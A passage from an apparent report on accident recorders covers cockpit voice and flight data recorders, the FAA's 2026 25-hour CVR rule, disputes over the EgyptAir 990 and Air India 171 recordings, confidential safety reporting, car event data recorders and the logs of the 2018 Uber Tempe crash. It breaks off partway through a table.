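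Transmitting flight data by satellite would have worked well for Air France 447, because its data link was working while the aircraft fell. It would have worked poorly for Malaysia Airlines 370, whose satellite terminal dropped off the network at some point after 01:07 and did not log on again until 02:25. The aircraft turned back between those times. Transmission depends on the antenna, the satellite link and the aircraft's electrical supply, while a recorder in the tail depends only on the electrical supply.

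ICAO requires some means of recovering recorder data promptly but leaves the choice of method open. The requirement applies only to large passenger types whose makers applied for design approval from 2021 onwards. Manufacturers keep building older designs for decades, so it will be a long time before most passengers fly on an aircraft that must meet it.

### Recorders without power

On 29 December 2024 a Jeju Air Boeing 737-800 arriving from Bangkok struck birds on its approach to Muan, in South Korea. The pilots declared an emergency, broke off the approach, then came back and landed with the landing gear up. The aircraft slid off the end of the runway, hit a concrete structure and exploded, killing 179 of the 181 people on board.

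Investigators had both recorders within days, but both had stopped about four minutes before impact, at about the time of the emergency call, according to TRT World's *South Korean crashed jet's black boxes stop recording before impact*. South Korean analysts noticed the gap in the cockpit audio and sent the CVR to the NTSB's laboratory in the United States. The laboratory could not recover the missing audio because the CVR had never stored it. Those four minutes would have covered the crew's discussion of the engines, the decision to land straight away and the reason the landing gear stayed up.

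The likely explanation is a loss of electrical power. The recorders on a 737-800 run on power from engine-driven generators, and the battery supplies only a few essential instruments. In July 2025 investigators told the bereaved families that the crew appeared to have shut down the less damaged engine. If so, this could help explain the power loss. The families disputed the account, and the investigators held back the statement they had planned to publish.

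Regulators knew about this weakness. In 1998 fire spread through the wiring of Swissair 111, an MD-11 that crashed off Nova Scotia, and its recorders stopped more than five minutes before the aircraft hit the water. Canadian and US investigators then asked for a backup supply to keep the CVR running for ten minutes after main power failed. In 2008 the FAA required this on aircraft built from April 2010. The Jeju Air 737 was built in 2009, so the requirement did not apply to it, though a ten-minute backup would have covered the missing period.

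A backup battery helps the FDR less than the CVR. A CVR needs only its own microphone, which the same battery can power, but an FDR stores readings from sensors and computers all over the aircraft and has little to record if they lose power. In the Jeju Air case, a backup would probably have saved the pilots' voices, the warning sounds and the engine noise, but not most of the FDR's parameters.

The latest CVRs have a built-in battery for backup power, as the FAA notes in its 2026 rule on recording time. The rule changes only how many hours a CVR must hold and applies only to newly built aircraft, so it does not add backup power to older ones.

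When a recording has a gap, the wreckage matters more, since investigators can learn from the position of a switch or the damage inside an engine. At Muan, the accident board's staff packed debris into large sacks in January 2025 and left it under tarpaulins on an asphalt road at the airport for about 14 months, although the rules called for storage safe from rain and snow (SBS News, *유족이 호미 들고 찾은 유해…뒤늦게 시작된 재수색*). The board had no plan for examining the debris in detail. A new examination that began in February 2026 found human remains in the wreckage. A government inquiry then asked for 12 people to be reprimanded, six of them board officials (KBS World, *Investigators Blame Poor Leadership for Inadequate Recovery Efforts*).

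The board had promised a final report by June 2026 but missed that date and said it would try to finish by the end of the year, as reported in NewsTomato's *(단독)기약 없는 무안참사 보고서…사조위 위원장도 3개월째 공석* (2026). One reason for the delay is that the government moved the board out of the transport ministry in February, because the ministry shared responsibility for the concrete structure that the aircraft hit. At the end of June the board still had no chair. No final report had appeared by November.

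Such delays are common. Investigators should generally finish within a year, yet countries publish final reports on only about half of the accidents they investigate under international rules, according to an airline industry official in The Straits Times' *Publication of air crash probes falls short, safety advocates say*. Other airlines learn little from even a complete recording if nobody publishes the investigators' findings.

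### Overwritten cockpit audio

During the 2017 near miss in San Francisco, the cockpit voice recorder on Air Canada 759 worked as designed, but it kept only two hours of audio, and the recording of the event had been overwritten by the time the NTSB learned of it 46 hours later.

On 5 January 2024, a panel covering an unused door opening blew out of Alaska Airlines Flight 1282, a Boeing 737 MAX 9, a few minutes after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, and everyone involved knew at once that there would be an investigation. The cockpit voice recorder (CVR) kept only the last two hours of audio, so someone had to cut its power to save the recording, normally by pulling its circuit breaker. By the time a maintenance team went to do so, the two hours were almost up.

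The loss of the recording did more damage to the Air Canada investigation than to the Alaska one. NTSB investigators could explain the Alaska accident without the audio because marks on the panel and a factory photograph showed that the bolts meant to hold it in place were already missing when the aircraft left the factory. They lost evidence of how the pilots and cabin crew managed to communicate after the cockpit door flew open and the noise made speech hard to hear. In the Air Canada case, the central question was what the crew perceived, and no other evidence could replace the recording.

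In October 2018 the NTSB recommended 25-hour cockpit voice recorders for all newly built aircraft that must carry a voice recorder. It listed 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which the recorder had overwritten the relevant sound. The FAA's table of such events, which starts in 2002, lists eight accidents and nine incidents, 17 in all. They include engine fires, severe turbulence, a bird strike, burst tyres and a tail that struck the runway.

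On 31 January 2024, less than four weeks after the Alaska accident, the NTSB wrote that overwritten audio had hampered at least 14 more investigations since the recommendation. There were as many cases in those five or so years as in the previous fifteen. The problem may have grown, but the NTSB was also paying closer attention to it by then, so the two counts are weak evidence of a trend.

The 25-hour minimum for the CVR matches the one for the FDR and should cover a long flight and the day around it. It doesn't guarantee that the sound survives, because the CVR also runs while the aircraft has power on the ground. If the Air Canada jet had power for more than 13 hours a day on average, a 25-hour recorder would also have erased the approach before the NTSB heard about it. The FAA's table also lists an aircraft that lost pitch control during take-off at Austin in 2013, which the NTSB did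 not hear about for four days. A 25-hour recorder would have erased that sound if the aircraft had power for a little over six hours a day. Longer memory gives people more time to notice that they should save a recording, but they still have to report the event and stop the recorder.

### The US rule of February 2026

A statute and an FAA rule now require 25-hour cockpit voice recorders (CVRs) in the United States. The FAA Reauthorization Act of 16 May 2024 set deadlines for fitting them to new and existing airliners. The FAA's rule of 2 February 2026 adds the requirement for new airliners to the regulations and extends it to smaller aircraft and business jets. The rule covers only aircraft that already had to carry a CVR.

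| Aircraft | Which ones need 25 hours | Source of the duty |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft flown by scheduled airlines, and other transport aircraft of types with 30 or more passenger seats | Those built on or after 16 May 2025 | Act and rule |
| Other aircraft of 59,525 pounds (27,000 kg) or more, with 29 or fewer seats | Those built on or after 2 February 2027 | Rule |
| Other aircraft below that weight | Those built on or after 2 February 2029 | Rule |
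| Existing airliners, including cargo versions | All, by 16 May 2030 | Act |

The weights are maximum take-off weights. The FAA set the two later dates in response to comments from manufacturers, including Bombardier, Embraer and Gulfstream, which build aircraft too small to fall under the international standard and needed time to certify new recorders in them. The FAA could not change the dates for airliners.

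The first version of the text mistakenly applied the second date to charter and commuter operators' aircraft that were above the weight limit *or* had 29 or fewer seats. Read literally, it would have applied to small aircraft two years early. The FAA (2026) changed "or" to "and" in a correction that took effect on 8 May.

In August 2026 the FAA issued a notice, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, reminding operators that they must refit existing airliners by 2030, a duty that does not appear in the rule. The agency said it can enforce the deadline without writing further regulation, and advised owners to check their fleets and start talking to manufacturers.

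### What the longer recordings cost

A 25-hour cockpit voice recorder (CVR) costs at most $5,209 more than a two-hour one, and sometimes hardly more. The FAA expects manufacturers to build about 30,000 aircraft that need a CVR for the US fleet over 20 years. Using the highest price difference, it estimates the total extra cost at $69.7 million, or $6.6 million a year, after discounting future spending at 7 per cent. The actual cost is probably lower, because many of these aircraft will fly abroad and would need the longer recorder anyway.

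The FAA calculated that the rule's benefits would equal its costs if it saved five lives in 20 years, valued at $13.7 million each, or $68.5 million in total. It did not try to estimate how many accidents the rule will prevent. The calculation slightly favours the rule because the FAA discounts the costs but not the value of the lives saved. At 7 per cent, preventing a death in the twentieth year would count for only about a quarter as much as preventing one today, so the break-even number depends on when the deaths are prevented. Still, the costs are small enough that a single improvement in airline safety could justify them.

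Refitting existing aircraft is more expensive because the owner has to buy a whole recorder instead of paying the difference between two models. Twenty commenters, including the NTSB, objected that the FAA's proposal didn't require it. The FAA replied that new recorders for 23,273 existing aircraft, at $25,000 each, would cost about $582 million before discounting, compared with $151 million for new aircraft. The NTSB counted only 13,500 existing aircraft, and L3Harris, a company that makes recorders, counted 8,243. The counts differ mostly because L3Harris left out non-commercial flying, while the NTSB left out aircraft with fewer than ten passenger seats, including cargo aircraft with none.

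L3Harris, which has an interest in selling recorders, also argued that the price was too high and that mechanics can usually swap one unit for another. The FAA largely agreed about the swap on modern aircraft but expected some older ones to need extra labour and parts.

Congress settled part of this argument by requiring the refit only for airliners. The FAA counts 7,809 aircraft in scheduled airline service. At the agency's price of $25,000 each, new recorders for all of them would cost about $195 million, a third of its estimate for the whole fleet, and airlines will retire some of those aircraft before 2030. Thousands of existing business jets and small charter aircraft can keep their two-hour recorders for as long as they fly.

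### Why the United States was later than Europe

The European Union decided in 2015 to require 25-hour recorders, and ICAO adopted a similar standard in 2016. Both apply to aircraft over 27,000 kg built after 1 January 2021, though ICAO's covers only commercial transport. The US requirement for new airliners began more than four years after that date.

Manufacturers had already designed and certified 25-hour units to meet the European and international requirements, and the FAA describes that length as "well within CVR capability", so technology doesn't explain the gap. The FAA's way of classifying aircraft explains a little of it. US recorder rules sort aircraft mainly by type of operation rather than by weight, so a US rule on the usual pattern would apply to many small aircraft that the international standard does not cover, and the FAA had to deal with their makers. Pilots' unions also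 objected to the longer recordings on privacy grounds.

But the FAA received these objections as comments on a proposal it did not publish until 4 December 2023, more than five years after the NTSB's recommendation. The FAA's account of the rule gives the dates but no reason for the five-year gap. The Alaska accident came a month after the proposal, Congress set its own deadlines four months later, and the FAA then took until February 2026 to adapt its rule to them. By then, the Act's requirement for new airliners had been in force for almost nine months.

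In the meantime, US airlines could keep taking delivery of aircraft with two-hour CVRs, provided they flew them only in US airspace. The Alaska Airlines 737, about two months old when the panel blew out, was one of these aircraft. An airline in Europe would have had to operate the same new aircraft with a 25-hour CVR.

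## Disputes over intention, privacy and blame in cockpit recordings

A 25-hour recorder makes investigators less likely to lose the sound they need, but even with a complete recording of a crash they can disagree about what a pilot meant to do, or whether a pilot did anything. In the crashes of EgyptAir 990 in 1999 and Air India 171 in 2025, flight data showed that the fuel controls for both engines had moved to cutoff in flight. On both voice recordings, one pilot asks the other about it. Much of the continuing argument about the two crashes concerns who may hear such recordings and what they may use them for.

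### EgyptAir 990

On 31 October 1999 a Boeing 767 flying from New York to Cairo dived into the Atlantic south of Nantucket, killing all 217 people on board. Egypt had the right to investigate because the aircraft was registered there and crashed in international waters, but it handed the task to the NTSB.

About half an hour after take-off, at 33,000 feet, the captain went to the toilet and left the relief first officer alone at the controls. The relief first officer said quietly, in Arabic, "I rely on God". About a minute later the autopilot disconnected and he said it again. The throttle levers then moved to idle, and about a second later the elevators moved to push the nose down. He repeated the phrase several more times. The captain came back during the dive, asking what was happening. Soon afterwards the two elevators, which normally move together, split, the left moving to raise the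 nose and the right to lower it. The engine fuel levers moved to cutoff. The captain asked "did you shut the engine?" and then told his colleague several times to pull with him. Both recorders stopped within seconds because the engines had powered them.

The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's control inputs had caused the crash. It interpreted the split elevators as a sign that the captain was pulling on his control column while the relief first officer pushed on his. It did not use the word suicide and said it had not determined the reason for the relief first officer's actions.

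Egypt's civil aviation authority concluded from the same recordings that he had not dived the aircraft deliberately, and that the evidence pointed to a fault in the elevator controls. Three hydraulic actuators move each elevator on a 767, and if two fail in the same direction they can overpower the third. Searchers had recovered parts of the right elevator's mechanism with sheared rivets and a sheared pin. Egypt thought this damage occurred before the dive, while the NTSB attributed it to the impact. Egypt also argued that the two pilots had been working together to recover the aircraft, and that a devout man might say "I rely on God" at any time.

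The NTSB's argument is stronger. Its engineers tested several combinations of actuator failures and found none that matched the recorded elevator movements, and they judged that a crew could have recovered from the failures they tested. An elevator fault would also not explain what happened with the throttles and fuel levers, whereas one person's actions could explain most of the sequence. However, the recorder stored the positions of the elevators, not the force each pilot applied to his control column, so the NTSB had to infer who was pushing. Investigators had already encountered the same gap in the data on the 737's rudder pedals.

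The recording also caused trouble outside the inquiry. Two weeks after the crash, US officials prepared to hand the case to the FBI as a possible crime, but held back when Egypt objected. Newspapers meanwhile reported that the relief first officer had said he had made his decision, but the tape contained no such words.

### Air India 171

On 12 June 2025 a Boeing 787 bound for London lost power in both engines seconds after taking off from Ahmedabad and hit a medical college hostel. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

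The aircraft had two combined recorders, each storing flight data and sound. The one in the tail was too badly damaged to read. The forward one had its own backup power supply, which the Jeju Air 737 lacked, and it kept running after the engines failed. It yielded about 49 hours of flight data and two hours of audio. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Preliminary Report* (2025) gives these times:

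| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:08:39 | Lift-off |
| About 08:08:42 | Airspeed peaks at 180 knots; immediately afterwards both fuel switches go from run to cutoff, one second apart |
| About 08:08:47 | Emergency turbine begins to supply hydraulic power |
| About 08:08:52 | Engine 1 switch returns to run |
| 08:08:56 | Engine 2 switch returns to run |
| About 08:09:05 | Mayday call |
| 08:09:11 | Recording stops |

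Both engines relit. The first had begun to recover when the aircraft hit the buildings, but the second was still losing speed.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (AAIB) published a two-sentence paraphrase of the cockpit conversation, in which one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel and the other answers that he did not. It did not give the time of the exchange or name the speakers. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring, but those roles do not show who spoke or who touched the switches. The pilot who asked the question evidently believed that the other had moved them. He may have seen it happen, or assumed it when he noticed the engines running down.

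The flight data also does not establish that a hand moved the switches. The recorder stored each switch's state, and the AAIB wrote only that the switches "transitioned". The switches have a lock that should prevent accidental movement. In 2018 the FAA circulated reports that some operators had found similar switches on Boeing 737s with the lock disengaged. It advised airlines to inspect their switches but did not require it, and Air India did not inspect its own. In 2019 and 2023, maintenance staff replaced the module that contains the switches, for reasons unrelated to the switches, and nobody had reported a fault in them since 2023.

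In the wreckage, investigators found both fuel switches in the run position, as the flight data showed. They also found the thrust levers near idle, although the recorder showed them at take-off thrust until impact. An investigator without the recording could easily have concluded that the pilots had reduced power.

### The Air India inquiry in December 2026

The Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) stressed that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion". IANS's *Air India Crash* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a minister told Parliament that investigators had found no abnormality in the locking mechanism of the fuel control switch and were still examining the complete thrust control module at the manufacturer's facility in Seattle. A working lock makes it less likely that vibration or an accidental knock moved the switches, but it does not establish who moved them or why.

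That month the AAIB also told India's Supreme Court that it had transcribed the voice recording and carried out a psychological autopsy, according to NDTV Profit's *Air India Crash Probe Nears End* (2026). A psychological autopsy reconstructs a dead person's state of mind from records and interviews. Investigators had also approached the two pilots' families and interviewed people who had flown with the pilots. The AAIB has published no results from this work.

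A draft final report was expected around October 2026. International rules then give the other countries involved 60 days to comment, so publication before December was unlikely. *‘In Final Stage…’, Centre To SC On Probe* (Saxena, 2026) reported that on 18 November the government's lawyer told the court the inquiry was at the "fag end", and the judges adjourned for two weeks. At the start of December the final report was still unpublished, and Eastern Eye's *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026) gave no date for it. No official document has established whether a pilot moved the switches.

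A recording can sometimes come close to proving intention. In March 2015 the captain of Germanwings 9525 left the cockpit and could not get back in. The voice recorder picked up his knocking, then blows on the door, and the steady breathing of the co-pilot, who did not answer. While the co-pilot was alone in the cockpit, the autopilot was set to descend to 100 feet, according to the flight data. All 150 people on board died. But much of the evidence about the co-pilot's intentions came from outside the aircraft. German prosecutors found searches about suicide and cockpit doors on his tablet, and medical records showed that he had been hiding an illness from his employer.

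### Cameras in the cockpit

An image recorder would store video of the cockpit in crash-protected memory. In 2000, a few months after the crash of EgyptAir 990, the NTSB asked the FAA to require one on every airliner that carried both a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. It wanted two hours of colour images showing the whole cockpit, including every control and everything the people inside did. It repeated the request in 2015. The FAA wrote a technical standard for image recorders but did not require airlines to install them.

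Video would be most useful where several people can reach the same control. On Air India 171, a camera pointed at the fuel switches would probably have shown whether a hand moved them, and whose. On EgyptAir 990, it could have shown whether the relief first officer was pushing his column forward. Neither recording would have explained why a pilot acted as he did. Video can also record what the cockpit displays showed, which may differ from the values in the flight data recorder, and whether smoke obscured them.

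The Air Line Pilots Association, the largest pilots' union in the United States, opposes cockpit cameras, partly because a leaked video of a crew's last minutes would hurt their families more than a transcript does. Pilots doubt that any law can stop a leak once an accident is in the news. The union also argues that viewers can confidently misread video, because someone who knows how the flight ended will see meaning in an ordinary gesture. It would rather spend the money on recording more flight data parameters and on routine monitoring. More parameters would help in a case like EgyptAir 990, since force sensors on each control column could show which pilot was pushing, but they would help less in determining who moved a small switch that either pilot can reach.

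As a compromise, ICAO's guidance allows designers to keep the head and shoulders of seated pilots out of the picture, which would still leave their hands visible on the controls. For large aircraft whose makers applied for design approval from 2023 onwards, ICAO also requires a recording of what the electronic displays show and how the crew operates switches and selectors. But a manufacturer can log switch positions electronically, without a camera. Air India's recorder logged the fuel switches this way, and the data did not settle whether a pilot had moved them.

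### Legal protection of recordings

Annex 13, ICAO's standard for accident investigation, requires countries to withhold cockpit voice and image recordings, and transcripts of them, for any purpose other than the investigation, unless a designated authority decides that the benefit of release outweighs the harm to this and future investigations. The same test applies to witness statements and medical information. The investigators' final report may include the parts of a transcript that matter to the analysis. A separate clause, with no balancing test, requires countries to keep the sound and images themselves from the public.

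India copied this structure into its 2025 rules, and the dispute over Air India 171 partly depends on it. The captain's father and the Federation of Indian Pilots want a committee under a retired Supreme Court judge to investigate the crash, and under the petition an outside committee would receive the voice recording. According to Saxena's *SC Told* (2026), the AAIB replied that Rule 17(5) is an "absolute statutory prohibition". But the rule as quoted forbids disclosure "to the public", and a judge's committee is not obviously the public. The AAIB also relies on Rule 17(1), which protects the recordings, witness statements and similar material unless the central government decides that disclosure is necessary. According to Asianet Newsable's *AI-171 crash*, the AAIB told the court that the government had made no such decision. The obstacle to a committee may therefore be a choice that the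 government could change.

US law forbids the NTSB to publish cockpit sound or video. The agency publishes the parts of the transcript it considers relevant, usually when it releases the rest of its factual evidence. Parties to a lawsuit normally cannot demand anything the NTSB has withheld. A judge may listen to the recording in private and release more of it if a party could not otherwise get a fair trial, but must then restrict its use to the case. Prosecutors have also used these recordings. In 2006 they played the one from United 93, hijacked on 11 September 2001, to the jury in the trial of Zacarias Moussaoui. The court released a transcript but not the sound.

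FAA rules bar the agency itself from using voice recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. Many pilots were still worried when the FAA proposed 25-hour recorders, and 37 commenters raised privacy concerns. Thirteen individuals and five pilots' or workers' organisations feared that recordings would be released without permission, while fourteen individuals and the Independent Pilots Association feared discipline or prosecution. Three people pointed out that a 25-hour recording would include earlier flights unrelated to an accident. Four others and the Teamsters union predicted that crews would censor themselves in case their employers misunderstood a conversation, and that this self-censorship could cause accidents.

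The FAA answered that its existing protections apply to a recording of any length, and that nobody had reported the agency misusing one or giving it to unauthorised people. It said it has no power over what an airline does with a recorder after getting it back, and told pilots to take that concern to the airlines. These answers address only the fear of the regulator, and an employer would have 23 more hours of conversation to listen to. The self-censorship argument is harder to weigh because neither the FAA nor the comments it summarised offered any measurement of the effect. Pilots have worked with voice recorders since the 1960s, which suggests that any effect is tolerable when the device keeps 30 minutes or two hours, but crews may feel differently about one that keeps a whole working day.

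### Routine flight data

Most of what airlines learn from recorded data comes from flights where nothing went badly wrong. Airlines collect the data with quick access recorders, the unprotected maintenance units that French investigators used in 1993. These often store more parameters than a flight data recorder, on a card or drive that staff can easily remove. Many newer ones send the data wirelessly after landing.

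Software checks every flight against set limits, such as the speed and rate of descent at 1,000 feet on the approach, and flags those that exceed them. One fast approach may mean little, but if a large share of flights into one airport arrive too fast, the cause may be the procedure or the instructions from air traffic control, and the airline can try to change them before an aircraft runs off the runway. ICAO has required such programmes for large commercial aircraft since 2005. In the United States they are voluntary and are called Flight Operational Quality Assurance.

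The programmes depend on pilots' consent, so airlines and unions usually agree to remove names from the data. If analysts need to know why a crew did something, a "gatekeeper", often a pilot chosen with the union, can identify the crew and talk to them in confidence. The FAA has promised not to punish airlines or their staff using data from programmes it has approved, except for criminal or deliberate acts. Many countries give accident recordings less protection, which is harder to grant when people have died or a court needs the evidence.

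### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

Flight data can show that an approach was too fast, but not that the pilot had misheard an instruction. The United States collects that kind of information through a confidential reporting scheme, which NASA has run since 1976. A proposed reporting scheme for AI incidents uses it as a model. The NASA scheme grew out of the crash of TWA 514, which flew into a mountain in Virginia in December 1974, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. They reported it within their own airline, but the warning did not reach TWA.

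The FAA first tried collecting reports itself, but pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the collection. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics, dispatchers and others involved in aviation can report. NASA's analysts read each report and may telephone the reporter for details. They then date-stamp the part of the form with the reporter's name and return it, so nobody can later obtain the name from NASA. They remove identifying details before the report enters a public database.

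Reporters get two protections. The FAA may not use a report as evidence against the person who sent it, except where it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of a violation some other way, it can still record the violation, but it will waive the fine or suspension on these conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
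- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report to NASA within ten days of the violation, or of learning about it.

The date-stamped strip returned to the reporter is proof that they filed a report. NASA passes reports of accidents to the NTSB and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice, with the names included. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it does not stop an employer from dismissing someone or a passenger from suing.

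The scheme has collected more than two million reports. Researchers cannot use them to calculate how often a problem occurs, because people choose what to report and NASA does not verify most of it. Pilots who fear a suspension also have more reason to report than those who noticed a hazard but broke no rule. But the reports describe what people thought and misunderstood, which no flight recorder captures.

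### Candour and accountability

Those who argue for protection worry that witnesses who fear a court will tell investigators less. As evidence, the AAIB told the Supreme Court that media coverage blaming the pilots had made some witnesses "restrictive and non-responsive", according to The Indian Express' *Air India crash* (2026).

That is some evidence that blame discourages witnesses from speaking, though it comes from an agency defending its control of the inquiry. It is weaker evidence for withholding the recording, because the coverage drew on the AAIB's two-sentence paraphrase. A longer extract with times and speakers might have reduced the speculation, but it might also have made the accusations against one pilot worse.

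The captain's father objects that secrecy has not protected his son. He alleges that AAIB officials who visited his home implied that the captain had cut off the fuel. The AAIB replied that such interviews are voluntary and are not meant to blame the crew. Another petitioner, the Safety Matters Foundation, objects that several of the investigators come from the civil aviation regulator, whose own conduct is in question. These are reasonable grounds for wanting someone else to hear the recording. If a report finds that a pilot moved the switches, his family will live with that finding even if the report assigns no blame, and they will have little chance of contesting it if they cannot examine the evidence.

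Prosecutors argue that evidence of a deliberate killing should reach a court, whatever a safety inquiry needs. Two days after the Germanwings crash, a French prosecutor described the voice recording at a press conference. Parts of it had already leaked to a newspaper, and pilots' groups protested the leak. The prosecutor called the crash deliberate before safety investigators had finished analysing the flight data, though the families and other airlines had reason to want to know at once.

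Some courts have treated what a person tells investigators differently from what a machine recorded. In 2015 a vintage jet crashed at the Shoreham air show in England, killing 11 people, but the pilot survived. The police asked for the film from cameras in his cockpit and for his statements to accident investigators. In 2016 the High Court released the film but not the statements, because releasing them would discourage others from speaking openly. A jury later acquitted the pilot of manslaughter.

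In 2022, Canada's Supreme Court similarly upheld an order giving the parties in a lawsuit a cockpit recording, on condition that they keep it confidential. Passengers were suing over an Air Canada jet that had hit the ground short of the runway at Halifax in 2015, and the pilots could not remember everything they had said in the cockpit.

The distinction is reasonable because a witness can decline to answer an investigator, but an airline pilot cannot legally fly without the voice recorder, so a recording of the flight exists whether or not a court may hear it. Pilots can still respond by talking less in the cockpit or by leaving the recorder running after a near miss, which can let it record over the incident. Either would deprive investigators of evidence, and a crew that talks less is also more likely to miss an error in flight.

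## Recorders in cars and self-driving vehicles, 2004–2026

Aviation recordings normally go to a public investigator, even when people disagree about who else may hear them. Road crashes are far more numerous, and most are never investigated that way. Nearly every new car in the United States has an event data recorder (EDR), which saves a few seconds of data around a crash. Vehicles with automated driving can also log what their software detected and planned. These logs can explain much more about a crash than EDR data can, but the company that built the driving system usually controls them.

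### What an event data recorder stores

The EDR is usually part of the module that fires the air bags. It writes new readings over old ones in temporary memory and copies them to permanent memory only when something triggers it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road vehicles in the United States, defines the trigger in its regulation 49 CFR Part 563. According to NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2023), the trigger is an air bag firing or a change in the car's speed of at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds.

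A change that fast is a deceleration of about 1.5 g, but braking on ordinary tyres reaches only about 1 g. A driver who brakes as hard as the car allows and just misses a cyclist therefore leaves no recording. A flight recorder would have recorded the near miss and kept the data until newer data overwrote it.

Every EDR under the regulation must store:

- the car's speed, the position of the accelerator and whether the driver was braking, in the seconds before the crash
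- the change in the car's speed during the impact, sampled 100 times a second for up to a quarter of a second
- whether the driver wore a seat belt, whether the air bag warning lamp was on, and when the front air bags fired

Recording steering data is optional, and the regulation's definition of EDR data excludes sound and video. A capacitor supplies enough power to finish saving the data if the crash cuts off the battery.

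The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) published a standard for vehicle recorders, IEEE 1616, in 2004, two years before NHTSA issued its regulation, and revised the standard in 2021. In *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) cite the standard as a precedent for their robot recorder.

Part 563 applies only to vehicles that have an EDR, and US law doesn't require one. NHTSA proposed a mandate in 2012 but withdrew it in 2019 because manufacturers were already installing EDRs in almost all new cars. The European Union has required them in all new cars since July 2024.

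### From five seconds to twenty

NHTSA proposed recording eight seconds of data before a crash. After public comments it settled on five, with two readings a second, partly because it feared that a longer recording could overload the processor and lose the data. In 2015 Congress told the agency to study whether five seconds was enough.

Researchers at Virginia Tech first examined EDR data from real crashes. The recordings missed the start of the driver's steering in 80 per cent of rear-end crashes, 64 per cent of intersection crashes and 88 per cent of crashes where a car left the road. The researchers then studied longer recordings from instrumented cars in everyday driving, and found that 20 seconds would cover drivers' actions in 90 per cent of cases, or 12.3 seconds if intersections were excluded.

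NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2024) therefore raised the requirement to 20 seconds at ten readings a second, or 201 readings of each quantity instead of 11. SAE, the automotive engineers' association, objected that the added seconds would almost always show steady driving, and General Motors considered eight seconds more than enough. Their objections are reasonable for many rear-end crashes, but at an intersection the longer recording could show whether a car stopped at a stop sign or rolled through it. The faster sampling should also help capture brief actions, such as a driver pressing the wrong pedal, that readings half a second apart can miss.

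Storing all seven of the affected quantities requires only about 1.3 kilobytes more per crash. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle, but manufacturers warned that some models would need larger capacitors and redesigned circuit boards. They also said they might switch off EDRs in models they could not redesign by the September 2027 deadline. The threat was credible because the rule does not apply to cars without an EDR.

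NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026) gives manufacturers more time. In the year from 1 September 2028, a quarter of the EDR-equipped vehicles each manufacturer builds must meet the new requirement. The share rises to half the next year and three-quarters the year after, and all EDR-equipped vehicles built from 1 September 2031 must comply. Small manufacturers and companies that alter or finish other firms' vehicles get one or two more years. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, opposed the delay.

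Neither version of the rule requires an EDR to record whether a driver-assistance system was on or what it was doing. The NTSB told NHTSA that investigators need this data to understand crashes involving these systems. NHTSA replied that Congress had asked it only about recording time, and left the matter for possible future rules.

### The recorder for automated driving

UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane-keeping systems. These steer, accelerate and brake on motorway-type roads while the driver does something else, but the driver must take over when asked. The regulation requires a separate recorder, the Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), that makes an entry when any of these things happens:

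- someone switches the system on or off, or the driver overrides it
- the system asks the driver to take over
- the system begins or ends an emergency manoeuvre, or begins to bring the car to a stop because the driver has not responded
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure, or the car detects a collision

Each entry has a date, a time to the second and, where relevant, a reason, such as a planned motorway exit or an unexpected event. Suppose a car hits a barrier and its driver blames the system. If the entries show that the system asked the driver to take over and that the driver switched it off eight seconds before the collision, the driver was in control. If neither event appears in the entries, the system was in control.

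NHTSA describes the DSSAD's entries as time-stamped "flags", in contrast to the EDR's series of measurements. The DSSAD doesn't store pictures, detected objects, predicted paths or the reasons for a manoeuvre. Data from both recorders could therefore show that the system was driving at 100 km/h and did not brake, but not whether it had detected the obstacle.

The United States has no equivalent requirement. An IEEE group asked NHTSA to adopt a related standard, IEEE 1616.1, which covers DSSADs, but the agency declined in May 2026 because the request was outside the scope of its rule. The agency said it would have to consider such recorders if a global UN regulation included them and the United States voted for that regulation.

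### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself at about 45 mph, with a human operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

The standard recorders could have revealed little about the cause of the crash. Herzberg and her bicycle were so much lighter than the SUV that hitting them would have slowed it by only two or three km/h, by a rough calculation from their masses. No air bag fired either, so an ordinary EDR might not have saved any data. A DSSAD would have shown that the system was driving until the operator turned the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact.

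Uber's development system had logged much more. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that the software combined data from radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It classified each object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". The class normally determined the goal assigned to the object, such as continuing along the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. To predict the object's path, the software combined this goal with the object's earlier positions, called its tracking history.

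Whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using the tracking history. Objects classed as "other" had no goal, so it treated them as stationary. The log shows how this affected its predictions for Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, from radar | None |
| 5.2 | Other, from lidar | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
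| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the SUV's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the SUV's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's path |

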